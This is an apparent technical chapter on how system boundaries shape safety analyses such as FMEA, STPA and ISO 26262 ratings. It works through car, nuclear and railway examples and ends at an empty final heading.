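An analyst doing an FMEA works through a list of parts, rather than screening a catalogue of hazards as nuclear analysts do. For each part, the analyst lists the failure modes (the ways it can fail) and traces the effects of each one up to the surrounding assembly and then to the whole system. NASA calls this a "bottom-up" technique and notes that it requires a fairly detailed design.

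The system boundary determines which parts an FMEA lists and how far the analyst follows the effects of each failure. If a car's fuel pump delivers too little fuel, the effect within the fuel system is low pressure, but the effect on the whole car may be a stalled engine in fast traffic. An analyst who stopped at the fuel system would not see how serious the failure was.

FMEA guidance differs on how far to trace a failure's effects. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the international standard, covers both local and global effects, including effects on people and the surroundings. In the car industry, analysts typically describe each failure as a chain of cause, failure mode and effect. *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach* (Rowzee, 2020) places the failure mode in the part under study, its cause at the level below and its effect at the level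 above. A pump supplier following this chain needs the carmaker to extend it to the driver and the road.

### One failure at a time

Vesely and colleagues demonstrate the method on their two redundant amplifiers, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 10⁻⁶ chance that both fail, assuming that the failures are independent and that either amplifier can always work without the other.

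An FMEA tests that assumption by separating the failure modes. An amplifier that fails "open" leaves the other one working, but one that fails "short" disables the whole system. In the example, 90% of failures are open, 5% are shorts and 5% belong to 28 other modes. The analysts do not know what all 28 would do, so they treat them as critical too. The probability that a single failure disables the system is then:

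2 × 10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 2 × 10⁻⁴

This is 200 times the figure from simple multiplication. The table has no row for both amplifiers failing open, which has a probability of (9 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. That omission hardly matters here, but if engineers eliminated every critical mode, the double failure would be the only one left, and the FMEA would not show it.

Analysts can examine pairs of failures in a separate table, but Vesely and colleagues consider this feasible only for fairly simple systems. A system with 100 failure modes has 4,950 pairs.

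### Diagrams of what crosses the line

AIAG and VDA, the US and German car industry bodies, published a joint FMEA handbook in 2019. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists GM, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that now accept it. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) includes material from the handbook.

VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) describes a seven-step method in which the team sets the boundaries of the analysis in the first step and draws the system's structure in the second. In a list of corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) describes the scope of the analysis as the functions inside the boundary, the relationships between the elements there, and their relationships with elements outside.

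The team can show all of this in a block diagram, also called a boundary diagram. Each part is a box inside the boundary, each external element is a box outside it, and arrows show what passes between them. Campean and Henshall draw one for an electric car's powertrain in *The Functional Basis for Failure Mode Avoidance in Automotive Systems Engineering Design*. It has six parts inside the boundary, including the charger, battery pack and motor, and seven elements outside, including the chassis, the driver and a single box labelled "Environment".

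An interface matrix turns the diagram into a checklist. The team lists the parts down the side, and the same parts plus the external elements across the top. In each cell, the team records whether the two elements touch and whether energy, material or information passes between them. The powertrain has 15 pairs of internal parts and 42 pairs that cross the boundary. The team checks each of these 57 pairs for four kinds of interface, which makes 228 questions to answer.

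A mark in a cell gives little information about the exchange, so Campean and Henshall add a table that describes each exchange and the function needed to manage it. For example, the chassis has to hold the motor in place, carry away its heat and ground it electrically. In the table, they also score each exchange from −2 if it harms the system's main function to +2 if it helps.

The third tool, the parameter diagram, covers one function at a time. It shows the input, the intended output, unwanted outputs such as vibration, and the "noise factors", which affect the result but are not under the engineer's direct control. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, lists five kinds. For a fuel pump, they could include:

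- **variation between parts:** a valve is slightly wider in one pump than in the next
- **wear:** the pump becomes less efficient with age
- **customer use:** the driver buys fuel with unusual additives
- **environment:** the fuel gets very hot
- **neighbouring systems:** the car's electrical system supplies too little voltage

Under AIAG's corrections, teams use the diagram only where it applies, so an FMEA that follows the handbook may not have one.

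Campean and Henshall argue that noise can affect a system only through an interface. If so, a team with a complete interface table would not need to brainstorm noise factors. This works well for low voltage, which reaches the pump through its wiring, but less well for a plastic part that becomes brittle with age, because that change happens inside the part. The table is also only as complete as the list of external elements, and a team that lists only "Environment" may not think of road salt.

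### A few rows for a fuel pump

Campean and Henshall also include a partial FMEA for a fuel pump whose function is to supply 150 litres an hour to the engine's injection rail at 4.2 bar. The failure mode is too little fuel, which can make the engine stall (severity 8 out of 10) or hesitate (7). The table shows five of the causes, with the boundary drawn around the pump and its valves.

| Cause | Where it arises | How often (1–10) | Recommended action |
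|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel sloshes in the tank | Outside | 10 | Add baffles or a jet pump |
| Low voltage | Outside | 9 | Make the pump more robust |
| Properties of the fuel | Outside | 6 | Make the pump's relief valve more robust |
| Pump wear | Inside | 3 | Make the pump more robust |
| Flapper valve stuck open | Inside | 3 | Reduce variation in manufacturing |

The three causes with the highest frequency ratings all come from outside the pump. An analyst who listed only the ways its parts could break would miss them. They appear here because the team started from the function and asked what could prevent it. The remedy may also be outside the boundary. Baffles, for example, go in the tank, which another team may design.

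Accendo Reliability's *FMEA Q and A* recommends that the FMEA list one function for every interface in the diagrams. In its example of a bicycle brake, a bolt joins the caliper to the pad, so the FMEA needs a function for that connection. A reviewer can then compare the diagrams with the FMEA and find any interface that has no function listed.

### Rules for pipes, valves and controllers

A nuclear plant contains so many connected pipes and cables that a team could draw the boundary of one system in many places. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guideline to Good Practices for Types of Maintenance Activities* (1993), also known as DOE-STD-1052-93, contains unusually concrete rules for choosing among them. The guide uses FMEA to decide which equipment needs preventive maintenance, and contractors do not have to adopt every part of it. Analysts mark the boundary on the plant's piping and electrical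 drawings as follows:

- End a piping boundary at a valve, and include the valve if its function is to isolate the system.
- Keep controllers and instruments with the components they control.
- Put a heat exchanger in the system that it cools.
- For a valve driven by compressed air, include the air line back to the first isolation valve off the main supply.
- Put equipment that serves only one system in that system, wherever it is. Sensors on the main steam line that send signals only to the feedwater controls belong to the feedwater system.
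- Keep redundant equipment within the same boundary.

Two teams that apply these rules to the same drawings should usually draw much the same boundary. The rule for controllers also keeps a control loop in one piece, which fits Vesely and colleagues' advice against splitting control systems between analyses.

The guide's general principle is that the boundary should enclose everything the system needs to do its job. Taken literally, this would include the electricity supply and whatever the supply depends on. The guide instead treats power, air, steam and signals that cross the boundary as inputs, "always assumed to be present and available when needed". A cooling pump's FMEA can therefore have rows for a seized bearing and a leaking seal, but none for a loss of power.

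The U.S. Department of Energy makes this assumption so that analysts do not need a fault tree to handle multiple failures. Its example is the circuit breaker that supplies a subsystem. If analysts include the breaker in the subsystem, they should use a fault tree to examine its failures together with those of the other components. Otherwise, they should analyse the breaker as a separate subsystem or as part of the electrical distribution system. That separate analysis can treat "supply power to the pump" as a function and a stopped pump as the effect of a failed breaker.

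This arrangement covers the missing row only if somebody also analyses the distribution system. Under the guide, staff rank the plant's systems by factors such as safety importance and maintenance cost, then analyse the ones they select. They might not select the distribution system, and the pump's FMEA would still assume that power was available.

An input can also be present but inadequate. The guide distinguishes functional failure from degraded performance, and analysts set the dividing line for each system. Suppose the electrical team counts anything above 85% of normal voltage as degraded, but the pump stalls below 90%. At 87%, the electrical team records no failure and the pump team assumes its supply is fine, so neither team has a row for the stalled pump, even though both followed the rules.

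A shared supply creates another problem, because one breaker may feed both a pump and its backup. The guide partly allows for this by having analysts judge each failure as though the redundant equipment were unavailable, so they will treat the loss of either pump as serious. But neither pump's rows will show that a single breaker can stop both, so whoever analyzes the distribution system has to trace the effects of a breaker failure to all the equipment it feeds.

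### Faults that cross between organizations

When different companies build the two sides of an interface, both may know too little to fill in the missing row. Campean and Henshall observe that a supplier's team is unlikely to understand the exchanges between its part and the rest of the car unless the carmaker passes on that information. They advise assigning each interface function to both sides at first and deciding later which side will provide it.

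Fault Hazard Analysis, a variant of FMEA, addresses this problem directly. According to Vesely and colleagues, engineers developed it for projects with many organizations, one of which acts as the integrator, and first used it to good purpose on the Minuteman III missile programme. Its form has the usual columns for components, failure modes and probabilities, but three others deal with the boundary:

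- **Effect of the failure:** the analyst traces it up to a relevant interface.
- **Upstream component:** the analyst names whatever could command or initiate the fault from elsewhere.
- **Causes of secondary failure:** the analyst lists the environmental and operating conditions to which the component is sensitive, with threshold levels.

A pump supplier might enter "no fuel at the outlet" in the first of these columns, "pump controller sends a stop command" in the second and "supply below 90% of normal voltage" in the third. If the electrical supplier's form lists a fault that can reduce the voltage to 87% of normal, the integrator can compare the two forms and see that this fault will stop the pump, which neither supplier could have known alone.

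The last two columns correspond to the command faults and secondary faults in a fault tree, so an analyst can reuse the entries there. They also replace the assumption that inputs are present with a statement of what each component needs. The method still depends on an integrator who reads all the forms and has the authority to demand missing entries. A supplier can also omit a condition because it has never tested the part under that condition.

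### When nothing has failed

FMEA is good at finding single failures because the analyst has to consider what would happen if each part failed. It is weaker when harm comes from parts that are all working as specified. The anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on the Washington ferry had not failed, so a list of part failures would not have included it.

Defenders of FMEA can reply that a good analysis also has rows for functions and interfaces. Campean and Henshall, for example, count performing a function when it is not required as a failure mode. Many failures also seem to arise at interfaces. Accendo Reliability's *Adding Clarity to Your FMEA* attributes up to half or more of all failure modes to interfaces, and Campean and Henshall cite research attributing the overwhelming majority of field failures to poorly managed interactions. These claims concern different things and do not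 give one reliable percentage, but both imply that a list of component failures is not enough.

Rowzee thinks the 2019 handbook gives interfaces too little weight. In the handbook's three-link chain, the cause of a failure is usually a component one level down. Low voltage, as a cause of pump failure, does not fit this chain easily because the electrical system is connected to the pump but is not one of its components. Rowzee's article promotes FMEA software that includes interface failures, so she has a commercial reason to stress this problem, but the pump example supports her. The handbook's scope includes relationships with external elements, so a team can add such causes and still follow it.

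Whether the team can use these extra rows to identify a case like the ferry depends on how it words the function. If it writes that the anti-theft device must "disable the car if it moves with the engine off", it has no failure to record, because the device did exactly that on the ferry. If it writes "disable the car if someone is stealing it", then disabling the car at any other time is a failure mode. The team would then have to ask what else could move a parked car, and might think of a tow truck or a ferry. Vesely and colleagues warn that analysts can mistake filling in forms for analysis, and either wording would complete the form here.

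## Are operators, drivers and maintainers inside the boundary?

A lane centering system steers a car along its lane, but the driver may still need to notice when the steering goes wrong and take the wheel in time. Becker and colleagues analyzed such a system with STPA, FMEA and the ISO 26262 risk ratings, so their study shows how each method treats the driver.

The driver's role depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines five levels above ordinary driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car drives itself in certain conditions, and a level 5 car drives itself in all conditions.

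### The driver as a controller

In STPA, the driver is a controller inside the system, just as the software is. The analyst lists the driver's control actions and asks how each could be unsafe. Becker and colleagues found 48 unsafe control actions, 21 of them by the driver. Nine of the driver's involve switching lane centering on, nine involve switching it off, and three involve taking back the steering.

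Their FMEA of the same system covers 13 components and connected systems, including the driver's buttons, the display and the sensors that monitor the driver. It does not cover the driver, and has no row for a driver who takes the wheel too late. The share of 21 in 48 depends on how finely the analysts divided the actions, so it does not measure how much of the danger comes from drivers.

The analyst then asks why the driver might act unsafely. Leveson and Thomas trace many unsafe actions to a wrong mental model, which can form when feedback is missing, late or misleading, or when the person misreads it. For example, if lane centering switches off and a dashboard icon goes dark, the driver may still believe that the car is steering. *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker et al., 2018) points out that drivers find unlit icons even harder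 to interpret than lit ones. An STPA analyst would therefore examine the display as well as the driver's attention.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, in which pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. When an aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots pressed harder and for longer. The better remedy was to change the software so that the pilots got the feedback they expected, because stronger pedals or more training would have left the cause in place.

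With the driver inside the system, Becker and colleagues also found that a safeguard can be dangerous. They assume that lane centering at levels 1 and 2 switches itself off when the driver stops paying attention. According to one owner's manual, this may happen within five seconds. They list this shutoff as an unsafe control action in their STPA results because the car may stop steering when the driver is not steering either.

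Analysts can extend the control structure upwards to the manufacturer and the regulator. Leveson and Thomas count government regulation, company culture, insurance and the courts as forms of control. An arrow from the manufacturer to the driver might represent the instruction to keep watching the road, and the analyst then has to ask what happens when a driver ignores that instruction.

STPA can show that a driver might take over too late, but not whether one driver in ten or one in a thousand would do so. Leveson and Thomas argue that human behaviour is not random in the way that a failure probability requires. Engineers who must decide how much to spend on a backup still need at least a rough estimate of how often drivers will take over too late.

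### Controllability

The driver is normally outside an ISO 26262 item. Becker and colleagues put the driver inside theirs, but when rating risk they treat the driver mainly as someone who might prevent a crash after the electronics fail.

Engineers express this reliance through the controllability rating, which can also account for the reactions of passengers and people near the car. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, engineers should assume an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training.

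An annex to the standard gives percentages for the classes. In C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, according to the annex as quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The last column below shows the integrity level when severity and exposure are both highest.

| Class | Meaning | Share who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
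| C0 | Controllable in general | Nearly everyone | None required |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

If a fault occurred in 1,000 cars, up to 10 drivers could be unable to avoid harm under a C1 rating, and up to 100 under a C2 rating.

Protean Electric's *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) calls controllability the critical factor in the rating and says the standard does not make clear how to build evidence for it. To be 95% confident from direct testing that at least 90% of drivers can cope with a fault, engineers would need 29 randomly chosen drivers to face it without a single failure. To show with the same confidence that at least 99% can cope, they would need 299. Even then, the result would apply only to drivers as alert as those in the test.

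### When the driver stops watching

Becker and colleagues rated level 2 systems twice, once for a design that keeps the driver engaged and once for a design that does not, where the driver may be unable to take over immediately. Four of the five hazards, including an unexpected loss of lane centering, rise from ASIL B to ASIL D when the driver is not engaged, even though the electronics can be identical. The fifth, steering too much, is already ASIL D with an engaged driver. At the highest severity and exposure, a rise from B to D corresponds to a change in controllability from C1 to C3.

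Brewer and colleagues use the Yerkes-Dodson law (1908) to explain why attention fades. The law holds that people perform a task best at a moderate level of arousal, so a driver with too little to do may lose interest. After several minutes of automated driving, the driver may not know that the car has been compensating for a slippery road or a pull to one side.

They also cite several measurements of how long drivers take to respond:

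- **Braking:** in simulators, drivers who had spent less than an hour in automated driving braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than they did in manual driving. At 120 km/h, a car covers 27 to 50 metres in that time.
- **Steering:** disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration warned them that they were leaving the lane. The cars went at most about a metre out of the lane.
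- **Attention:** other studies suggest that it takes around 10 seconds for a driver's attention to return to the road. At 120 km/h, that is 333 metres.

These figures measure different things. A driver who turns the wheel after 0.7 seconds may not yet understand the traffic, so the shortest figure does not show that a driver can take over in under a second. That figure also depends on a warning, and a lane centering system that loses power may give none. The studies are good evidence against assuming an immediate takeover, but they do not establish one safe handover time for every road and driver.

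A changed assumption about the driver can also affect equipment outside the item. In a separate study of electric power steering, Brewer and colleagues assumed an engaged driver, so one safe response to a motor fault was to switch off the power assistance in a controlled way and let the driver steer unaided. If lane centering relies on the same steering and the driver is not watching, that response may leave nobody steering. Another system, such as brakes applied unequally to the two sides, would have to keep the car in its lane until the driver took over. The steering team might miss this need in its own analysis because it had assumed the driver would be ready.

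Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for automation levels 4 and 5. They used a controllability rating of C3 throughout because some of these cars have no steering wheel or pedals. In *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the rating is expected to rise to C3 from level 3 upwards. Giving every hazard the same rating is cautious, but the rating then no longer helps engineers tell hazards apart.

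*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) reports that a workshop on automated driving identified a need to re-examine controllability when people and machines share control. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes two replacements for the driver's reaction. "Transferability" is the car's own ability to fall back to a safe condition, and "predictability" is how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. Engineers could then give different hazards different ratings again. But a fallback system might share a power supply or a software error with the system it replaces, and predictability depends on a new assumption about pedestrians and other drivers.

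### Foreseeable misuse

Brewer and colleagues treat a driver's inattention while using a level 2 automation system as foreseeable misuse. The designers did not intend it, but they had reason to expect it from several reports of drivers misusing such systems. Warnings in the owner's manual had not prevented the misuse.

In an ISO 26262 analysis, this misuse makes a malfunction harder to control. ISO 21448 also applies when nothing has malfunctioned, such as when worn lane markings cause the car to leave its lane. If the driver might be reading a phone at the time, engineers have to consider both the camera's limits and the driver's predictable behaviour.

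Misuse can contribute to harm in two ways. A driver may create the hazard directly by using lane centering on a road it was not designed for. A driver who reads a phone on a suitable road is less able to correct the car if it leaves its lane, although reading the phone does not make it leave. Engineers might prevent the first with a map that restricts where the system works and the second with a camera that monitors the driver's eyes.

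ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse that clearly violates the intended use. This keeps the analysis manageable, but the line between abuse and other misuse can be hard to draw when many drivers adopt the same trick to silence an alert. The standard also includes an evaluation of the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and a process for observing and resolving problems during operation (ISO, 2022), so engineers can revise their assumptions once they see how people use the car.

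### Human failure events

Analysts doing a probabilistic risk assessment can include human mistakes in the model alongside equipment failures. They enter each mistake as a human failure event, which represents the loss of a function because someone took a wrong action or failed to take a necessary one. In a fault tree for the car, "the driver does not take over in time" could join "lane centering stops working" at an AND gate.

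NRC training material lists several choices for analysts. They can treat the whole response as one event or divide it into tasks and subtasks, and they can put it in the event tree or in a fault tree. They also have to decide whether to include outside organizations as well as the plant's staff. For the car, that last choice might determine whether the model includes a remote assistance centre.

The next step is to estimate the probability, a task known as human reliability analysis. In IDHEAS-ECA, a method that NRC developed for nuclear plants, analysts estimate two parts. The first, Pt, is the probability that people need more time than they have. The second, Pc, is the probability that they fail even with enough time, for example because they miss a signal, misunderstand it, choose the wrong response or carry it out badly. The total is:

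P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

As an invented example, suppose 4% of attentive drivers need more time to take over than the car gives them, and 2% would fail for another reason. About 6% would then fail (1 − 0.96 × 0.98). If 30% of inattentive drivers need more time and the 2% stays the same, about 31% of them would fail. If every failed takeover led to harm, attentive drivers would correspond to C2 and inattentive drivers to C3. The result depends on how many drivers are inattentive and how much time they need.

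**Dependence.** A car may give a driver a second chance to respond, for example by sounding another alarm. If the two responses were independent, the chance of missing both would be 6% of 6%, or 0.36%. But a driver who has fallen asleep is likely to miss both. THERP, an older method that shaped much of nuclear practice, accounts for this with five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, N is the probability of the second error when considered alone.

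| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | With N = 6% | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 6% | 0.36% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 10.7% | 0.64% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 19.4% | 1.2% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 53% | 3.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 6% |

An analyst who assumed independence when dependence was high would underestimate the chance of missing both alarms by a factor of nearly nine. Choosing the level of dependence takes judgement. Errors are more likely to be linked when the same person makes both, when they happen close together, or when both rest on the same misunderstanding, so a second alarm that sounds just like the first may add little protection.

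Most human failure events in a standard model are omissions, such as an operator not starting a pump. Analysts can find these by listing the actions needed to respond to an accident and asking what happens if nobody takes them. They have no comparable list for errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action. A driver could brake hard, turn the wrong way, press the accelerator or switch off a working system. Each act could start a different accident sequence, and analysts rarely have enough data to estimate how often it would happen. They therefore often leave these errors out of their models, although a wrong action can do more harm than inaction.

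STPA prompts analysts more directly to consider human error, because they ask what would happen if someone took each control action at the wrong time. In the aircraft braking example, Leveson and Thomas list the crew switching off the brake controller while it is still needed to prevent a skid. STPA doesn't assign the error a probability, but analysts can record it if the action is in the diagram.

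Other simplifications make the calculated risk too high. NRC mentions recovery actions that analysts do not credit because staff have no training or written procedure for them. In the car, a passenger might notice the danger and shout. Leaving out this kind of help is usually prudent, but analysts cannot assume that this offsets leaving out errors of commission, because the two omissions may affect the calculated risk by very different amounts.

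### Factory workers and garages

Analysts doing a design FMEA usually treat the user as a noise factor, meaning a source of variation that the product must tolerate. For example, some drivers grip the steering wheel firmly and others rest one finger on it. If a car uses a steering torque sensor to monitor attention, engineers have to make the sensor work for both. If it doesn't, analysts count this as a sensor failure and treat the driver's grip as a condition of use.

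In a process FMEA, analysts study how a factory makes the product, so they can list a worker's error as a cause. A worker might mount the lane camera at a slight angle, which would make the car miscalculate its position. The team could design a bracket that fits only one way, or add an alignment check at the end of the production line. Either is likely to work better than telling workers to be more careful.

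Both analyses can leave out maintainers. Suppose a garage replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera at the same slight angle. The factory's process FMEA would not normally cover the garage's work. Becker and colleagues cover a camera that breaks, but they exclude failures due to improper maintenance, including incorrect parts and missed inspections, so their report does not cover a camera misaligned by a mechanic.

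The exclusion is defensible if someone else analyses maintenance. Analysts already include maintenance errors in nuclear fault trees, such as technicians leaving a valve closed after a test. An STPA analyst could add the garage as a controller and ask how the mechanic would know that the camera needs realigning. The carmaker might then program the car to keep lane centering off until someone has completed the alignment.

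### Assumptions and models of behaviour

Leaving people outside the boundary keeps an analysis small and avoids invented human error rates. This is reasonable when engineers state what they expect of people and somebody checks those expectations. For level 2 driving, engineers expected the driver to take over immediately, but evidence on response times and misuse shows that drivers do not always do so.

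Bringing people inside the boundary replaces that assumption with a model, which can also be wrong. The International HRA Empirical Study tested models of this kind for nuclear operators. Fourteen crews worked through simulated accidents in a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The teams' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. A follow-up study in the United States found that teams could disagree substantially even when they used the same method. Few crews fail at easy tasks, so a study of this size tests the analysts' ranking of tasks better than their estimates of small probabilities.

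A single error probability for the driver would therefore look more exact than the evidence allows. Becker and colleagues' pair of ratings for level 2 is often more useful, because it shows how much of the safety case depends on an attentive driver without requiring an estimate of how many drivers are attentive. A carmaker that wants the lower integrity levels then has to show that its design keeps drivers engaged.

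Brewer and colleagues propose test scenarios in which engineers inject faults into the car and check that it reaches a safe state. They note that finding out how drivers behave when those faults occur would take a separate human factors study.

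## Who sets the boundary, and how much does the choice change the findings?

European railway law gives the decision to a named party. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, whoever wants to change part of the railway is the "proposer". This might be a train operator, the manager of the tracks or a manufacturer. If the change is significant for safety, the proposer has to define the system before looking for hazards. The definition must cover at least:

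- the system's objective
- its functions and elements, including human and operational ones where relevant
- its boundary, including other systems that interact with it
- its physical and functional interfaces
- its environment, such as heat, vibration, electromagnetic interference and the way people use the system
- existing safety measures and, later, the safety requirements that result from the assessment
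- the assumptions that limit the assessment

A proposer cannot avoid a hazard by defining a small system, because the proposer must also manage the risks of fitting that system into the railway as a whole. When companies cannot agree on who should handle a hazard at an interface, the proposer must find a solution. The law therefore names someone to deal with the hazards of combined systems, which Leveson's advice on shared control does not.

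An independent assessor then checks how the proposer carried out the process and whether the results are suitable. The assessor can question the system definition, but has limited power. Unless the law has already designated an assessor, the proposer appoints one, who may work in the proposer's own organization. The assessor learns about the change from the proposer's documents, so anything missing from them may also be missing from the assessment. The proposer decides whether and how to act on the assessor's conclusions, but must justify any disagreement in writing.

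The proposer also decides whether the change is significant. If it is not, the proposer only has to document the reasons. One criterion is the credible worst-case result of a failure, taking into account safety barriers outside the system. A proposer who relies too heavily on an outside barrier could therefore wrongly conclude that no independent assessment is needed. Under another criterion, the proposer has to consider recent changes that also seemed insignificant, which makes it harder to avoid assessment by splitting a large change into small ones.

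### Why boundaries follow contracts

The European Commission does not let a proposer give a company safety requirements beyond that company's responsibility and "domain of control". Like STPA's designer-control rule, this restriction gives analysts a reason to draw boundaries where a company's responsibility ends. A company that needs a safety measure it cannot carry out can transfer the hazard to another company, but only if the other company agrees.

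Regulators can also influence the boundary. When a US government team studied an electronic steering system, it largely adopted a United Nations regulation's definition of steering equipment. Its analysis stopped where the steering forces reached the road wheels, so it excluded worn tires.

Leveson (2013) explains in *An STPA Primer* that someone responsible for the system has to choose which losses to consider, because the choice commits money and effort. Governments usually decide for nuclear weapons, and national or international associations often decide for commercial aviation. In other cases, one company may decide, or the choice may depend on its insurer's requirements or its concerns about being sued.

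A boundary based on contracts makes clear who has to act, but it can leave out people who have no contract. In the railway regulation, the "actors" who cooperate on hazards are the parties involved in applying it, directly or through contracts. Passengers and people who live beside the line would not normally be included, although they could be hurt.

### Whose interests count

In 1983, Werner Ulrich set out critical systems heuristics, a method for questioning such boundaries. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, argue that every analysis is partial, in that it covers only some of the facts that might matter and serves some people better than others. They therefore distinguish the people involved in designing a system from those affected but not involved. In Guyana, for example, many land-use projects affected the Makushi people without directly involving them.

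The method consists of 12 questions, three each on motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The table applies four of the questions to an invented case in which a railway wants to replace a staffed level crossing with an automatic one.

| Subject | Boundary question | At the level crossing |
|---|---|---|
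| Motivation | Who is the intended beneficiary? | Only train passengers, or also people crossing the track? |
| Control | What is outside the decision maker's control? | Must the railway accept the road traffic as it is, or could it ask the council to reroute it? |
| Knowledge | What counts as relevant knowledge? | Only signal engineering, or also what the crossing attendant has seen? |
| Legitimacy | Who represents people who are harmed but not involved? | Who speaks for a wheelchair user who needs longer to cross? |

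If the answer to the last question is "nobody", the railway might set the barrier timing for a brisk walker and never list someone crossing slowly as a hazard. The attendant used to wait for slow pedestrians, so the automatic crossing could be more dangerous for them even if every part worked.

Ulrich's method does not produce one correct boundary. According to i2insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), once people can see what a claim leaves out, choosing the boundary is a question of legitimacy rather than validity. The Fault Tree Handbook's two tests cover validity and feasibility, but not legitimacy.

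The argument about legitimacy is strong for the choice of losses, because no measurement can determine whether a railway should count a wheelchair user's long detour as a loss. People with different interests can decide that together. The argument is weaker for causes. A faulty relay can hold the barrier open even if everyone affected agreed to leave relays out of the study, so someone with technical knowledge still has to find out what could cause a loss.

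### Why engineers need a limit

Engineers can reply that the questions have no natural end. A council could reroute the traffic, a government could fund a bridge, and a different planning policy decades ago might have kept the houses on one side of the track. An analysis that included all of this might never produce a requirement anyone could implement.

Leveson's rule that a hazard must be a state designers want to prevent serves the same purpose. Two cars can collide only if both are on the road, but engineers can't require that only one car be on the road at a time. They can require a cruise control system to keep enough braking distance between the cars.

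Ulrich and Reynolds agree that no analysis can include everything. They want people to state the limit and examine it from several points of view. A team can do this without widening the system indefinitely. At the crossing, the railway could ask local people which losses matter before its engineers draw the control structure. The engineers would still leave out the bridge, but they would have to set a barrier time that suited people who cross slowly.

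This consultation takes time, and the people who attend may not represent everyone affected. Consultation is easier to justify when the system could seriously harm people who have no other way to influence its design.

### One steering system, three methods

The US government team's steering study shows how much the findings can vary when the scope stays the same. In a steer-by-wire car, sensors measure how the driver turns the steering wheel, and a control module sets how far a motor turns the road wheels. In normal operation, no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) defined one such system, including steerable rear wheels, and applied three methods to it.

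The three methods were STPA, a functional FMEA, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, analysts list what a system is meant to do and apply guidewords such as "more than intended" or "incorrect direction" to each function. For example, "more than intended" could mean that a sensor measures more torque than the driver applied.

| Method | Starting point | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 24 functions | 138 malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to a hazard; 6 vehicle-level hazards |
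| STPA, unsafe control actions | 7 control actions | 51 unsafe control actions; 6 vehicle-level hazards |
| Functional FMEA | 8 steering subsystems and components, 3 connected systems | 16 failure modes, 110 potential faults |
| STPA, causes | 51 unsafe control actions | 760 causal factors |

HAZOP and STPA produced similar hazards, differing mainly in how finely the analysts divided them. For instance, the STPA list had one hazard for unintended sideways motion when the control module wrongly resolved conflicting steering requests, and another for the same motion from other causes. The team treated these as one hazard. Six hazards remained after the team merged the two lists and checked them against a published example for power steering.

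STPA added more detail about when a command would be dangerous. At low speed, turning the rear wheels opposite to the front wheels helps the car make a tight turn. At high speed, the same command could make the car turn too sharply. The analysts found this by checking each command against combinations of conditions, including whether the car was above the speed limit for that type of steering. The FMEA added specific equipment faults, such as a short circuit or a corrupted software parameter in the control module.

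The team turned the six hazards into five safety goals:

- Prevent the car from steering itself when neither the driver nor another vehicle system has asked it to.
- Provide the correct amount of steering in time.
- Prevent a loss of steering.
- Prevent the rear wheels from slowing the car unintentionally.
- Give the driver the correct feedback through the steering wheel.

The first three goals have the strictest integrity level, ASIL D. The team then derived 81 functional safety requirements by combining the FMEA and STPA results with safety strategies and industry practice. It used HAZOP to find the hazards but not to derive the requirements directly. The team did not divide the 81 requirements by method, so the total does not show how many it would have missed without STPA or without the FMEA.

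Analysts can count a disturbance separately for each component or connection it affects, so the totals depend on how finely they divide the system. STPA's 760 causal factors therefore don't show that it was seven times as thorough as the FMEA, which listed 110 faults. Two categories, external disturbances and harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle, account for 451 of the 760 factors, or 59%. Yet only 15 of the 81 requirements apply to the power supply, the communication system and other connected systems. Engineers can often respond to an outside cause by changing their own equipment, for example by shielding a sensor from electrical interference.

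Knopf (2019) used a much wider boundary in *Comprehensive Concept-Phase System Safety Analysis for Hybrid-Electric Vehicles Utilizing Automated Driving Functions*. He examined five hazard analysis techniques across 11 vehicle systems and derived 116 safety goals and 950 functional requirements. That is about 86 requirements per system, close to the 81 for steer-by-wire. This suggests that much of the difference between 81 and 950 comes from the number of systems, so the larger total does not mean that Knopf studied each system more thoroughly. The similarity may be a coincidence, however, because another analyst could split one requirement into three.

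### Hazards that the scope removed

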